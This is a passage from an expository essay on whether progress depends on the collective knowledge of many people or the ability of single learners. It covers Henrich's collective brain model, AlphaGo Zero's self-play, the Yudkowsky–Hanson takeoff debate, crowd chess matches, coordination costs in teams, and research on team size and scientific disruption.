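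That objection is fair, but it creates some risk that the theory could explain any result, because researchers could decide how connected a group was after seeing its toolkit. To avoid this, they would have to measure contact first. The logarithm also makes the theory hard to test, because doubling the number of learners adds only 0.69β to the change in skill. A sample of ten or twenty societies that differ in climate, diet and history could easily miss such an effect, or show one by chance.

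### Groups in the laboratory

In experiments, researchers avoid the problem of contact by deciding who can see whom. Derex and colleagues (2013) showed groups how to make two virtual tools, a simple one that earned little and a complex one that earned more but was easier to get wrong. Henrich and colleagues report that small groups were much more likely to revert to the simple tool and permanently lose the complex one. Other teams have used knots, jigsaw puzzles and virtual totem poles, and mostly found that larger groups end up with better products. One study found no effect of group size, perhaps because its task was too easy.

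The participants could see how well the others had done and choose whom to copy. They often didn't choose the best person, and group size still mattered. This supports the theory, since Henrich's assumption that everyone copies the best is the most obviously unrealistic part of his model. But the experiments make success unusually easy to see. Outside a laboratory, a hunter who comes home with more meat may be more skilled or luckier, or may have hunted more often.

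Some field evidence also comes from Bell's study of women in Tonga who were learning an unfamiliar weaving technique. Their skills followed the lopsided curve that Henrich had assumed, and Bell's estimates of α and β suggested that losses were quite possible when teachers weren't skilled enough. The technique had died out in Tonga after European contact, and the weavers were reconstructing it from a tattered museum piece.

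More contact can also hold a group back. In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups* (2016), Derex and Boyd compared groups of the same size in which people could see either everyone's work or only some of it. In the fully connected groups, everybody copied whoever was ahead, and the variety of approaches collapsed. The partly connected groups kept several approaches going that they could later combine, and they reached complex solutions that the fully connected groups never found. In Henrich's terms, full contact raised N, the number of people one could learn from, but reduced β, the spread of what they did. His formula treats N and β as separate, so it misses this trade-off.

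### Whom people copy, and what they copy

Vaesen and colleagues also reject the model on theoretical grounds. If people copy only their parents, or copy whatever is most common, group size has no effect on skill. If they copy at random, group size matters only within a certain range. They argue that studies of hunter-gatherers mostly find children learning from their parents.

Henrich and colleagues accept the observation but say it captures only the first stage of learning, in which children copy their parents. Children later copy someone else if that person is clearly better. Aka foragers in central Africa, for example, say they learned most skills from a parent, but young men learn elephant hunting from great hunters. People in the Congo Basin learn from their parents which foods to avoid, then revise the list after about age twenty under the influence of people outside the family. Self-reports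 would miss this if people remember only who taught them first. In Henrich's model, group size has an effect even if people copy the best only occasionally, so the replies seem stronger here than on Tasmania.

The two sides also disagree about what happens when skill declines. Vaesen and colleagues imagine a population that catches 100 fish a day with nets, loses some members to disease and now catches 90. They see no reason for the survivors to give up nets, since there are fewer people to feed and they could practise more, store food or trade. Henrich and colleagues answer that tools often fail completely rather than getting slightly worse. An archer who forgets how to make a bowstring, for example, can no longer make a working bow. Both sides can be right, depending on the tool, but the fishing example does show a gap in the model, which leaves out the possibility that people notice the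 decline and put in more effort.

In *Reply to Henrich et al* (2016), Vaesen, Collard and colleagues narrow their criticism. They write that they never denied that population size matters in cultural evolution, but objected to archaeologists' habit of using it to explain particular changes in the past. Population size can therefore still be considered a possible cause, with experiments to support it, but how often it caused such changes remains an open question.

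The philosopher Ellen Clarke and the psychologist Cecilia Heyes (2016) reviewed Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success* in *The swashbuckling anthropologist*. They agree that accumulated culture explains much of human success, but object that Henrich never explains why good designs should spread. He wants the process to be blind, so that culture can be smarter than the people who carry it. But if people can't recognise a better design, it's unclear why they would copy it more often than a worse one. Clarke and Heyes suggest one possible answer, which is that people copy those who are older or more prestigious, and these people may happen to own better tools. The process then needs only a modest link between prestige and good design.

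They also find it odd that "skilfulness" increases in the 2004 model, because they take it to mean how much learning a tool requires, and nobody would copy a tool because it was harder to use. They seem to have misread the term. Henrich (2006) says he meant "skill" to include knowledge, and his examples in the original paper include how straight an arrow shaft is. Difficulty enters the model through α and β. But the confusion is understandable, because he uses the model to explain the loss of complex tools, and a population can become more skilled without its tools becoming more complex.

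Clarke and Heyes also criticise Henrich for treating the human talent for learning from others as largely genetic. They think culture may build much of it, and cite a twin study in which genes accounted for only 30% of the variation in two-year-olds' ability to imitate. On their view, humans inherit a sociable temperament and unusually powerful general abilities to learn and remember, then pick up specialised ways of learning from other people. If so, α isn't a fixed property of the human brain, and a society that invents better teaching lowers it and can maintain harder skills with the same number of people. But individual capability matters more in their account than in Henrich's, because they replace the inherited talent for learning from others with better general learning, which belongs to the individual.

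### More people, more ideas

The economist Michael Kremer arrived at the importance of numbers by another route, in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). Suppose that each person has the same small chance of inventing something, and that everyone can use an invention once it exists. Twice as many people will then produce twice as many inventions. With A for the level of technology, P for population and g for a constant:

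(dA/dt)/A = gP

For most of history, better technology fed more people and didn't make them much richer, so population rose along with technology. More people then produced more inventions, which fed still more people. The population growth rate should therefore rise as the population gets larger, and over most of history and prehistory it roughly did. The pattern broke down in the later twentieth century, when richer families were having fewer children.

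Kremer also used the rising seas as a natural experiment, since they separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island, which lies between Tasmania and the mainland. If all five began with similar technology, the largest should have advanced furthest by about 1500, when Europeans were starting to reconnect them. The order fits, with the Old World ahead, followed by the Americas with their farms and cities, then the hunter-gatherers of Australia, then Tasmania. The people of Flinders Island had died out.

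Five regions is a small sample, and they differed in much besides size, including their crops and animals. Tasmania appears in both Kremer's test and Henrich's, so the two aren't independent. In the interview with Patel, Henrich uses a similar argument to explain why nobody in the Americas used wheels for transport, although some Mayan toys had them. Patel suggests that there were no suitable animals to pull a cart. Henrich answers that dogs and llamas can pull one, and that Eurasia had more people, spread along an east–west belt where ideas could travel easily.

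Kremer and Henrich agree that larger populations speed progress but differ greatly on how much. In Kremer's equation, increasing the population from a thousand to a million makes technology grow a thousand times faster. In Henrich's, the same increase makes skill rise about fifteen times faster for a craft with α/β = 7. The comparison is loose because the two rates are in different units, but the difference is large. Kremer's model counts every invention as a new contribution and assumes that nothing is forgotten. In Henrich's model, only the best result in each generation counts, so most learners' efforts add nothing.

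### When the learners are machines

A developer can copy an AI model exactly by copying its *weights*, the numbers that hold what it learned in training. Nothing is lost, so α is zero. But as Henrich notes in the 2004 paper, perfect replication makes β zero as well. The formula then gives Δ = 0 for any N, so even making a million copies would neither lose know-how nor add any.

In an intermediate case, machines still have to learn some things from each other's reports, but they lose a tenth as much as people do and their results vary a tenth as much. The ratio α/β is unchanged, so they need the same 616 learners and progress at a tenth of the speed. If their results vary only a twentieth as much as people's, because they share the same training and make the same mistakes, the ratio rises to 14 and the threshold to about 675,000. Only independent copies count toward N, so a thousand systems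 that give the same answer count as one learner.

Henrich similarly tells Patel that a huge number of innovations began as copying mistakes, and that he'd worry about a system of AIs that was too uniform and met too few shocks. Patel replies that one could copy a successful team of AIs a thousand times and also try out many different versions of it. Henrich grants that enough variants could solve the problem. Neither offers measurements, but Patel's point identifies a difference between AIs and people. In human learning, imperfect imitation produces both the losses and the lucky improvements. A machine can keep an exact copy of the best version so far and vary the others on purpose, so it can have a low α without giving up β.

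An AI system would still have to know which version is best. Henrich's model assumes that everyone can identify the best net-maker without effort, which is nearly true for nets because people can count the fish. But an AI system that produces a thousand variants of a drug has to wait for somebody to test them.

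## Where one learner overtook a human tradition

In the board game Go, two versions of a player can settle which is better by playing each other and counting the score. People have also played Go for thousands of years, experts teach it to children, and books record standard openings and tactics. The game therefore allows a fairly direct contest between one learner and the stored knowledge of many generations. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, ran that contest in 2017 with a program called AlphaGo Zero, which won decisively.

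### How AlphaGo Zero learned

Earlier versions of AlphaGo began by studying games between strong human players, then improved by playing against themselves. AlphaGo Zero used no human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* how it started from the rules and a neural network set to random values, so its first moves were random too.

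For any position, the network gives two outputs. One is a list of probabilities p, a first guess at which moves are good. The other is v, an estimate of who will win, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Before each move, the program also looks ahead by following 1,600 lines of play on an internal board, which takes about 0.4 seconds. At each step along a line, it picks the move with the highest value of

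Q + U, with U proportional to P/(1 + N)

Q is the average of the network's estimates for the positions already reached through that move, P is the probability the network first gave the move, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. Suppose two moves look equally good so far, and the network gave one of them 60% and the other 10%. After the search has tried the first move 11 times, its U is proportional to 0.6/12, or 0.05. The second move is still untried, so its U is proportional to 0.1/1, or 0.1, and the search tries it next. The search mostly follows the network's probabilities but also checks moves that the network may underrate.

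The program then chooses its move according to how often the search tried each one. If the network gave a move 10% but the search tried it 640 times out of 1,600, its probability rises to 40%. These new probabilities, π, are usually much better than the first guesses. The program plays a whole game against itself this way and records the result z, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

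(z − v)² − π · log p

plus a small term that keeps the network's numbers from growing too large. The first part falls when the network predicts the winner better, and the second when its guesses move closer to what the search found. The next time a similar position comes up, the network will give that move something nearer to 40% before any search, and the search can start from there. So the search improves the network, and the improved network makes the next search better.

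New versions also played test matches, and the best version so far produced the games for the next round of training. This resembles how learners copy the best net-maker in Henrich's model, except that the copy is exact and nobody has to guess which version is best.

After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero captured stones greedily, like a human beginner. At 19 hours it had learned the fundamentals, and at 36 hours it was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had trained for months and beaten the champion Lee Sedol. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0. The researchers then trained a larger network for 40 days and 29 million games, and it won 89 games out of 100 against AlphaGo Master, the strongest earlier version. The table gives ratings on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games.

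| Version | Learned from | Chips used in play | Elo | Best-known result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Human games, then self-play | 176 GPUs | 3,144 | Beat the European champion, 2015 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Human games, then self-play | 48 TPUs | 3,739 | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1, 2016 |
| AlphaGo Master | Human games, then self-play | 4 TPUs | 4,858 | Beat top professionals 60–0 online, 2017 |
| AlphaGo Zero (40 days) | Self-play only | 4 TPUs | 5,185 | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11, 2017 |

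(GPUs and TPUs are chips suited to neural networks. TPUs are Google's own design.)

### What the human games were worth

Silver and colleagues also trained a network with AlphaGo Zero's design to predict the moves of strong human players. This network played better at first and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it in playing strength within 24 hours and ended up much stronger. The comparison comes close to the test for the binding limit, because the two networks differ mainly in where their knowledge comes from. But the second network only imitated people and never practised against itself, so the result shows the limits of imitation more than the limits of inherited knowledge.

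AlphaGo Master is a fairer comparison because it started from human games and then used the same self-play method as AlphaGo Zero. It became far stronger than any person. Its loss to AlphaGo Zero can't show that the human games did harm, because Master also kept some hand-written features from earlier versions. The match does show that a program could do without the human games. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard corner sequences that professionals use, then came to use variations that nobody had known more often. It learned ladders, a capturing sequence that human beginners learn early, surprisingly late. Much of the human tradition was evidently sound, but a program could replace it with what it learned from days of self-play.

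The program did inherit a good deal from another tradition, computer science. The 17 people who wrote the paper took the search method from earlier Go programs and the type of network, a residual network, from image recognition. When they compared designs on the same set of games, the residual network added more than 600 Elo points, and merging two separate networks into one added about another 600.

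The phrase "one learner" also needs qualifying, because many copies played at once and supplied data to a single network. If a game lasts 200 moves at 0.4 seconds each, 4.9 million games take about 12 years to play one after another, so finishing in three days required roughly 1,500 games at a time. A person who played five games a day would need about 2,700 years. In Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans*, the computer scientist Pedro Domingos calls the sheer number of games an advance. The finished player ran on a single machine, so its strength counts as individual capability, even though it came from parallel practice. The player also needed time to search for good moves. Without search, the 40-day network's rating fell from 5,185 to 3,055, below AlphaGo Fan.

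### What Yudkowsky and Hanson made of it

Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted the result as evidence for his side. As he understood Hanson, accumulated knowledge in each field and specialized parts from many companies were supposed to keep any one system from racing ahead. But a single laboratory built AlphaGo Zero, which was simpler than its predecessors and played better without the centuries of accumulated human knowledge about Go. Yudkowsky had mostly argued that self-improvement would cause a fast takeoff, but computer Go went from no serious wins against professionals to far beyond them in about two years without any program redesigning itself. He admits that he lost money betting against that speed, because "reality held a more extreme position than I did".

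He expected the objection that Go is a closed system, in which a program can practise without looking at the outside world, and answered that people had the same closed system and still needed centuries. To keep the objection, a critic has to assume that the wider world contains facts that are slow to learn however fast a machine thinks, and that AI can't quickly absorb the ones people have already collected. The second assumption has become less plausible, since language models take in a large share of human writing in a single training run. The first is harder to dismiss, because faster thinking doesn't shorten the wait to see how a drug affects patients after five years.

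Hanson replied that he had never doubted that AI could speed up economic growth. His question was whether one small system could outdo the rest of the world across tasks as varied as those in the whole economy. Computer science already had simple, general tools with superhuman performance, such as methods for sorting lists or fitting a line to data, and AlphaGo Zero was one more. Most practical software still combines many such tools in complicated ways, and managing that complexity is usually the hard part, so finding another good tool was little evidence either way.

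I think that undersells the result.

Earlier Go programs were the sort of complicated combination that Hanson describes, with hand-written features, two networks and fast random playouts. AlphaGo Zero did better without them, so a simple method can sometimes replace a complicated one. But Hanson's point about breadth still holds, because the trained program could play only Go.

In a later online conversation with Cotra and Yudkowsky about AI forecasts, the AI researcher Paul Christiano said Yudkowsky still seemed to overestimate how big a jump AlphaGo had been. The ratings partly support both of them. In a chart in *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017), the first version, AlphaGo Fan, is about 1,200 points above Crazy Stone, an earlier program. That is a large jump, although AlphaGo Fan's 176 chips may account for part of it. The rating then rose in steps of about 600, 1,100 and 300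 points. Progress was very fast, but it took several rounds of work by the same team.

### What a learner needs to make its own knowledge

Silver and colleagues list everything about Go that they built into AlphaGo Zero. The program had the exact rules, including which moves are legal and how to score a finished game. Its network matched the 19-by-19 grid, and its training used the fact that rotating or reflecting a position changes nothing important. The list is short, but similar lists could be written for few other activities.

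Because the game's rules are exact, the program can simulate it perfectly, so whatever works in practice games also works in a real match. A robot that practises in a simulated kitchen, however, may learn habits that fail in a real one, because real plates are slippery in ways the programmers left out.

Scoring is instant and beyond dispute, so the program can check its judgement after every game. When a company changes its strategy, the result may take years to appear, and people may then disagree about what caused it. Trials also take almost no time or resources. If each one took a day, as a quick laboratory experiment might, 4.9 million in a row would take more than 13,000 years, and running a thousand at a time would still take 13 years.

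A two-player game also provides an opponent of the right strength. AlphaGo Zero played itself, so its opponent improved at the same rate, and even the random early games had a winner to learn from. A program that tried random molecules as cancer cures might fail every time and learn very little.

When all these conditions hold, the supply of human knowledge no longer limits learning, because a learner can produce new knowledge faster than it could use up what humans have. When one of them fails, learning can go only as fast as results arrive from the real world. Silver and Hassabis hoped to apply similar techniques to protein folding, energy use and the search for new materials. Success in these fields is fairly easy to define, but checking it can require a laboratory or a power plant.

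### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics meets more of the conditions than most fields. Proofs follow exact rules, and a computer can check every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. Checking takes little time compared with most experiments, so a system can make many attempts and keep those that succeed.

One measure of progress is FrontierMath, a collection of difficult math problems from the research institute Epoch AI. When Epoch launched Tier 4, the hardest level, in July 2025, the best AI score was about 5%. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to QbitAI's September 2026 article *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*. The first test had 50 problems and the second was a corrected set of 43, but the corrections alone can't plausibly explain such a large rise.

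The score is evidence of individual capability, because one model achieved it. But the model learned from human text. It didn't start from axioms the way AlphaGo Zero started from the rules of Go. Experts had also done part of the work by choosing the problems and making sure they had definite answers.

In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model that it hadn't released. The model was producing new mathematics as well as answering set questions. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* reports that many of them come with Lean proofs, and that OpenAI warns of possible errors in the rest. Even with a Lean proof, a person has to check that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims. Mathematicians have to read the others before anyone can know how many of the 722 manuscripts contain discoveries.

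The total also doesn't show how many attempts failed, or how many copies of the model worked at once. If most attempts failed, a good proof checker and plenty of computing power might matter as much as the model's ability. AlphaGo Zero replaced a human tradition, but the mathematical models extend one, since the definitions, the earlier theorems and Lean itself came from people. So the mathematical results are weaker evidence that a learner can do without a tradition, though they cover a much wider range of thinking than Go does.

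### What professional players learned from the machines

After AlphaGo, human players had a new source of knowledge. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analyzed 5.8 million moves from professional games between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to compare each player's chance of winning after the actual move with the chance after the program's best move. The quality of human decisions improved comparatively little for 66 years, then rose substantially after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of other superhuman programs in 2017.

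Players also departed from known move sequences earlier in the game. The researchers found the first move in each game that produced a sequence new to their records. Before the AI programs, these moves scored about 0.61 points lower on the quality index than comparable familiar moves. Afterwards, the gap was only about 0.09 points.

Professionals seem to have picked up some general ideas from the programs, rather than only memorising their moves. Shin and colleagues found that the moves that differed from KataGo's first choice, about 60% of the total, had also improved. So had moves after the twentieth, by which point 99% of games had reached a position new to the records, and moves made just after an opponent had departed from the program's recommendations. However, the study has no comparison group of professionals who never saw an AI program play. An AI program also graded the moves, so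 its grades may be too high for a style that AI had made popular.

Professional Go improved slowly for a long time despite having many dedicated players and good records, which a simple version of the collective brain theory does not easily explain. One possible reason is that everyone copied the same successful style, as the fully connected groups did in Derex and Boyd's experiment. People with the same brains later played better within a few years of seeing better examples, so the players' brains had not been the only limit. They had also lacked ideas from outside their own tradition, which one strong learner supplied.

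### Thousands of players against one champion

A group can pool its thinking on a single game, much as a tradition pools people's work over centuries. In 1999 the world chess champion Garry Kasparov played against more than 50,000 people on the internet, who chose each of their moves by vote. Anatoly Karpov, another champion, had easily beaten a crowd of voters in 1996, so the organisers of Kasparov's match added structure. Four young players studied each position and recommended moves, which the voters could discuss on a bulletin board.

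One of the four advisers, fifteen-year-old Irina Krush, kept a growing tree of possible continuations and added suggestions and corrections from the bulletin board. This saved people from repeating one another's work and gave voters a reason to trust the result. Much stronger players began sending her their ideas. The crowd followed her recommendation on every move from the 10th to the 50th, even when the other three advisers all preferred a different move.

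Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, and said he had never put so much effort into a game. The crowd relied on one organiser, which helped it for most of the game. But on move 54 it followed her recommendation and gave Kasparov a forced win, although another adviser had suggested a move that would have held the draw. Kasparov also admitted to reading the public bulletin board, so the crowd's open discussion helped him too.

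Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-rated player, faced a larger crowd of 143,000 players in 2025. Each side had 24 hours to make its move (Rediff, 2025). The game used a shuffled starting position, which made memorised openings much less useful. TarjeiJS reports in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players* that the crowd had five coaches, cast 508,000 votes and posted more than 30,000 comments. The crowd drew after 32 moves. On average, about 16,000 players, or one in nine, voted on each move.

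Neither match shows that many weak players can together play as well as a champion. The 1999 crowd had help from grandmasters and chess programs, and by 2025 a program on an ordinary phone could beat Carlsen, so a few voters who consulted one could have improved the crowd's moves. Both crowds also had about a day for each move, far more time than a normal game allows. Even with those advantages, one crowd lost and the other drew, whereas AlphaGo Zero never lost a game to the program that had beaten Lee Sedol.

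Organisation still made a visible difference. On move five, 35% of the voters chose a move that would have given away a piece, and the crowd avoided it by only 700 votes. Dane Mattson, one of the crowd's five coaches, recalls that its discussion became more organised after a discouraging moment on move 12, as the players began to look for moves by Carlsen that might beat them and to agree on replies in advance. Carlsen said he didn't get a single chance after the opening.

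## Dividing intellectual work and the cost of coordinating it

The chess players who faced Carlsen all worked on the same question of what move to play next. In most intellectual work, people instead split a job into parts, and each learns to do one part well. A hospital has surgeons and pharmacists, who couldn't do each other's jobs without retraining. This lets the hospital use far more knowledge than any one employee has, but its staff have to coordinate their work, which takes time and sometimes goes wrong.

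### Gains and costs of a larger team

Adam Smith thought that specialisation depended mainly on the size of the market. A village, for example, has too few patients to keep a heart surgeon busy. Becker and Murphy (1992), in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, argue that the division of labour is more often limited by the cost of coordinating specialists. In their model, making a product requires completing many tasks, and all workers start out equally able. In a team of n people, each person does 1/n of the tasks, and so has n times as long for each task as someone working alone. They spend part of that time learning to do the task better. Output per person then grows in proportion to n^θ, where θ is larger the more such learning pays off.

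If that were all, everyone in the market should join one enormous team. But people may shirk when they receive only a small share of the result, or demand more money when nobody else can do their part. They also misunderstand one another. Let B be output per person before these problems, H the general knowledge that workers have, and C the coordination cost per person. Net output per person is

y = B(H, n) − C(n)

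A team is the best size when an extra member would add as much to C as to B. For example, suppose B is 10√n and each colleague reduces a person's output by one unit, so that C is n − 1.

| Team size | B | C | Net output per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 4 | 20 | 3 | 17 |
| 25 | 50 | 24 | 26 |
| 64 | 80 | 63 | 17 |
| 100 | 100 | 99 | 1 |

Net output per person is highest in a team of 25. In a team of 100, people are twice as good at their own tasks, but coordination uses up 99 of the 100 units each person produces. If coordination used up half as much at every team size, the best size would rise to 100 and net output per person to 50.5. Doubling B at every team size would also raise the best size to 100, but net output per person would reach 101.

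This example favours better workers over better coordination. In this model, raising B by one per cent always adds more output than cutting C by one per cent, because B is larger than C whenever the team produces anything. That doesn't settle which limit binds in practice, since halving the time people spend in meetings may be much easier than doubling what they can do. B also includes the gains from dividing the work, so it measures more than individual capability.

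Becker and Murphy illustrate the trade-off with children's doctors. A paediatrician who treated only one disease would know more about it, but parents often don't know what is wrong with their child and would have to visit several such doctors. Most paediatricians therefore treat a wide range of diseases, and specialists handle those, such as cancer, that take a great deal of knowledge to treat. Another way to reduce coordination is for one person to learn two specialties, as economists do when they also train as lawyers. Fewer health economists take a medical degree, because it costs much more.

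In the model, more knowledge makes larger teams worthwhile because it makes specialised training more productive. Probably no more than 15% of physicians were specialists in the nineteenth century, compared with more than 75% of American physicians when Becker and Murphy wrote.

### Why adding people can make a project later

The software engineer Frederick Brooks managed the development of IBM's operating system OS/360, which took about 5,000 person-years between 1963 and 1966 and came out late. Brooks (1975), in *The Mythical Man-Month*, counted the channels of communication that a team needs if every member has to coordinate with every other:

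n(n − 1)/2

Three people need three channels, 10 need 45, and 100 need 4,950. Growing from 10 people to 100 multiplies the number of channels by 110. The n − 1 in the table above is the number of channels each person has, one for each colleague.

Jobs differ in how much communication they need. Brooks notes that people reaping wheat can split a field and hardly speak, so twice as many workers finish in about half the time. At the other extreme, a pregnancy takes nine months no matter how many women are available. Software lies in between, because programmers can write parts of a program separately but must then make the parts work together and find the errors, often one after another.

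Brooks gives the example of three programmers who have four months to do 12 person-months of work. The first quarter of the work takes them two months instead of one. With nine person-months of work left and two months to go, their manager adds two people. One of the original three spends the third month training the newcomers, so only two people make progress. At the end of that month, at least seven person-months of work remain, and five people have one month to do it. They also have to divide the work again among five and test more connections between the parts, so they finish no sooner than the original three would have. Brooks's law is "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." He calls this an outrageous oversimplification, and it applies best to projects near their deadline, when little time is left to make up for the time spent on training.

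His count of channels is also a worst case. If 100 people form ten groups of ten, and only the ten group leaders talk across groups, they need 495 channels instead of 4,950. But a leader may not pass on a detail that someone in another group needed.

A small team of brilliant people spends less time communicating, but can still be too slow for a large project. In a study that Brooks cites, the best of a group of experienced programmers were about ten times as productive as the worst. He imagines ten programmers who are each seven times as productive as mediocre ones, and assumes that the team gains another factor of seven by communicating less. They would still need ten years to build OS/360, by which time it might be obsolete. Brooks liked a proposal by Harlan Mills to organise programmers like a surgical team, in which a chief programmer designs and writes the program while up to nine others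 test it, keep the records and build tools. The design then comes from one or two people, and a large project needs to coordinate only the chief programmers.

### Passing hard problems upward

People spend less time communicating if they ask for help only when they need it. *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (Garicano, 2000) shows why a firm might then arrange its knowledge in layers, with production workers learning to solve the most common problems and passing the rest to specialists. This arrangement makes sense when it's hard to find out who can solve a given problem, because otherwise workers could go straight to the right person.

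Suppose that a worker faces ten problems a day and can solve nine of them. An expert who takes 15 minutes to solve each remaining problem can solve 32 in an eight-hour day, so she can support 32 workers. Together they solve 320 problems a day, and she handles only a tenth of them. If the workers learned to solve half of the problems they now pass on, or if she worked twice as fast, she could support 64 workers. Her knowledge is worth much more in this arrangement than if she worked alone and spent most of her day on easy problems.

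Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, in *Organization and Inequality in a Knowledge Economy*, find the same pattern in a model of a whole economy, where highly skilled people spread their knowledge through large teams. Less skilled people learn less than they would working alone, because they can ask the more skilled for help. Garicano and Hubbard, in *The Return to Knowledge Hierarchies*, fit a related model to the earnings and organisation of American lawyers and estimate that hierarchies raise the lawyers' production by at least 30%. That estimate depends on how accurately the model predicts what lawyers would do without hierarchies.

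Hierarchies make individual and collective capability hard to separate, because one expert's skill determines which problems the whole group can solve, while how many problems benefit from that skill depends on the group. Hierarchies also rely on workers noticing when a problem is beyond them.

### The burden of knowledge

Each generation adds to what the next could learn, but people still begin life knowing nothing and learn at a limited rate. *As Science Evolves* expresses this limit as a ratio. If someone has time to read Q papers in her training and N exist, she can know at most Q/N of them. A person who can read 10,000 papers can cover a tenth of a field that has 100,000, but only a hundredth once the field has grown to a million. Covering the field would then take at least 100 people instead of 10, and if they all had to talk to each other, they'd need 4,950 channels instead of 45.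 Few projects need everything in a field, but as fields grow, projects tend to need more people and more communication between them.

The economist Benjamin Jones calls this the burden of knowledge. People can respond by studying for longer, which leaves less time to invent, or by narrowing their expertise, which forces them to work in teams. *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’* (Jones, 2008) gives the microprocessor as an example. Ted Hoff had the idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither knew how to turn the design into a working chip. They needed Federico Faggin, who by one account was probably the only person in the world who knew how.

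Jones looked for both responses in American patents. Between 1975 and 1999, the average number of inventors on a patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33. Inventors' age at first patent rose by about 0.66 years per decade. Inventors who worked alone became less likely to switch fields between patents, which Jones interprets as a 6% increase in specialisation per decade.

Cheaper travel and telephone calls could also have made teams larger, since lower coordination costs raise the best team size in Becker and Murphy's model, but they wouldn't obviously make people start inventing later. The differences between fields also fit the burden of knowledge better. Jones measured how much earlier work a patent built on by counting the patents it cited, the patents those cited, and so on. In fields where patents built on more earlier work, teams were larger and inventors more specialised. Drug patents had 2.91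 inventors on average, compared with 1.41 for amusement devices.

Surprisingly, inventors started at about 29 in nearly every field. Jones's explanation is that few people will study longer for one field if another pays as well after less training, so fields with more to learn divide that knowledge more finely. Jones could find birth dates for only about a quarter of the inventors he looked up, and these weren't a random sample, which weakens the age data.

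As teams have grown, each researcher also seems to contribute less to progress. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) estimates how much research effort it takes to keep technology improving at a steady rate. Its best-known example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip. Keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s, so by this measure each researcher contributed less than an eighteenth as much to the growth rate.

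The burden of knowledge is one possible reason. Another is that researchers found the easy improvements first, which economists call "fishing out". Jones's model allows for both, and they slow growth in much the same way. But they call for different remedies, because faster learning would lighten the burden of knowledge but wouldn't replenish the easy discoveries.

### What large and small teams produce

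Research has moved towards teams in almost every scientific field. Over the second half of the twentieth century, the average number of authors on a paper in science and engineering rose from 1.9 to 3.5. Teams also became more common in fields that need no expensive equipment, such as mathematics, where the share of papers with more than one author rose from 19% to 57%. By 2000, team papers in science and engineering received 2.1 times as many citations on average as solo papers, up from 1.7 times in 1955. They were also 6.3 times as likely to receive at least a thousand citations.

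Those figures compare papers, whereas Becker and Murphy's model is about output per person. Dividing the citations by the number of authors would remove the advantage of teams, but that isn't quite fair either, because people often work on several papers at once. Citations also don't distinguish a paper that opens a new subject from one that advances an existing subject.

Wu, Wang and Evans, in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, published in 2019, tried to separate the two in more than 65 million papers, patents and software products. They used a disruption index, which for a given paper F is

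D = (N_F − N_B)/(N_F + N_B + N_R)

N_F is the number of later papers that cite paper F but nothing on its reference list, N_B is the number that cite both, and N_R is the number that cite something on the list but not F. The idea is that later researchers who build on a disruptive paper no longer need its sources. If 30 later papers cite only F, 10 cite both and 60 cite only its sources, then D is (30 − 10) / 100, or 0.2. Wu and colleagues found that disruption fell as teams grew. Their 2017 preprint, *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, also reports that larger teams built on newer and more popular work.

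But the score also depends on how many sources F lists. If F had listed a few more standard references, and 10 of the 30 papers that cited only F happened to cite one of these as well, N_F and N_B would both be 20 and D would be zero, although F would contain the same discovery. *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (Huang and Xie, 2026) shows that larger teams list more references. When Huang and Xie randomly deleted references until teams of every size had lists of similar length, the result reversed, and larger teams scored as more disruptive.

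Lin, Li and Wu (2025) had defended the original finding in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*. They reported that it holds after accounting for the length of reference lists, and that small teams can look worse over five years because their work may take a decade or more to have its full effect. Huang and Xie's reversal appears at every period they tried, from two years to thirty, so a short measurement period can't explain it. However, deleting references changes the index in several ways at once, and Huang and Xie don't claim that it isolates a cause.

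They also built a version of the index that compares a paper with one reference at a time. It identified recognised breakthroughs better than the original did, and larger teams again scored higher. Nobel Prize-winning papers in their data had 6.45 authors on average, against 2.22 for papers from the same field and decade. But prize committees may more readily notice well-funded groups, which tend to be large.

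The effect of team size may be too small to matter much in either direction. Petersen and colleagues (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, found that larger teams were slightly more disruptive, but teams of two and teams of 25 differed by only 0.09 standard deviations. Leibel and Bornmann (2025), in *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*, ran every statistical model they considered plausible and found that larger teams had a small disadvantage of doubtful practical importance. These studies can't show what would happen if a particular team doubled in size, because researchers choose team sizes to suit their problems. If most teams are already near the best size for what they do, team size should predict little about the quality of their work.

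### Whether a group has an ability of its own

Two teams of the same size, with equally clever members, can perform very differently. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Woolley, Chabris and colleagues asked whether some groups are better at working together in general. They put 699 people into groups of two to five and gave them varied tasks, including puzzles, brainstorming and negotiation. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, much as people do on the parts of an IQ test. A single factor accounted for more than 40% of the variation in scores.

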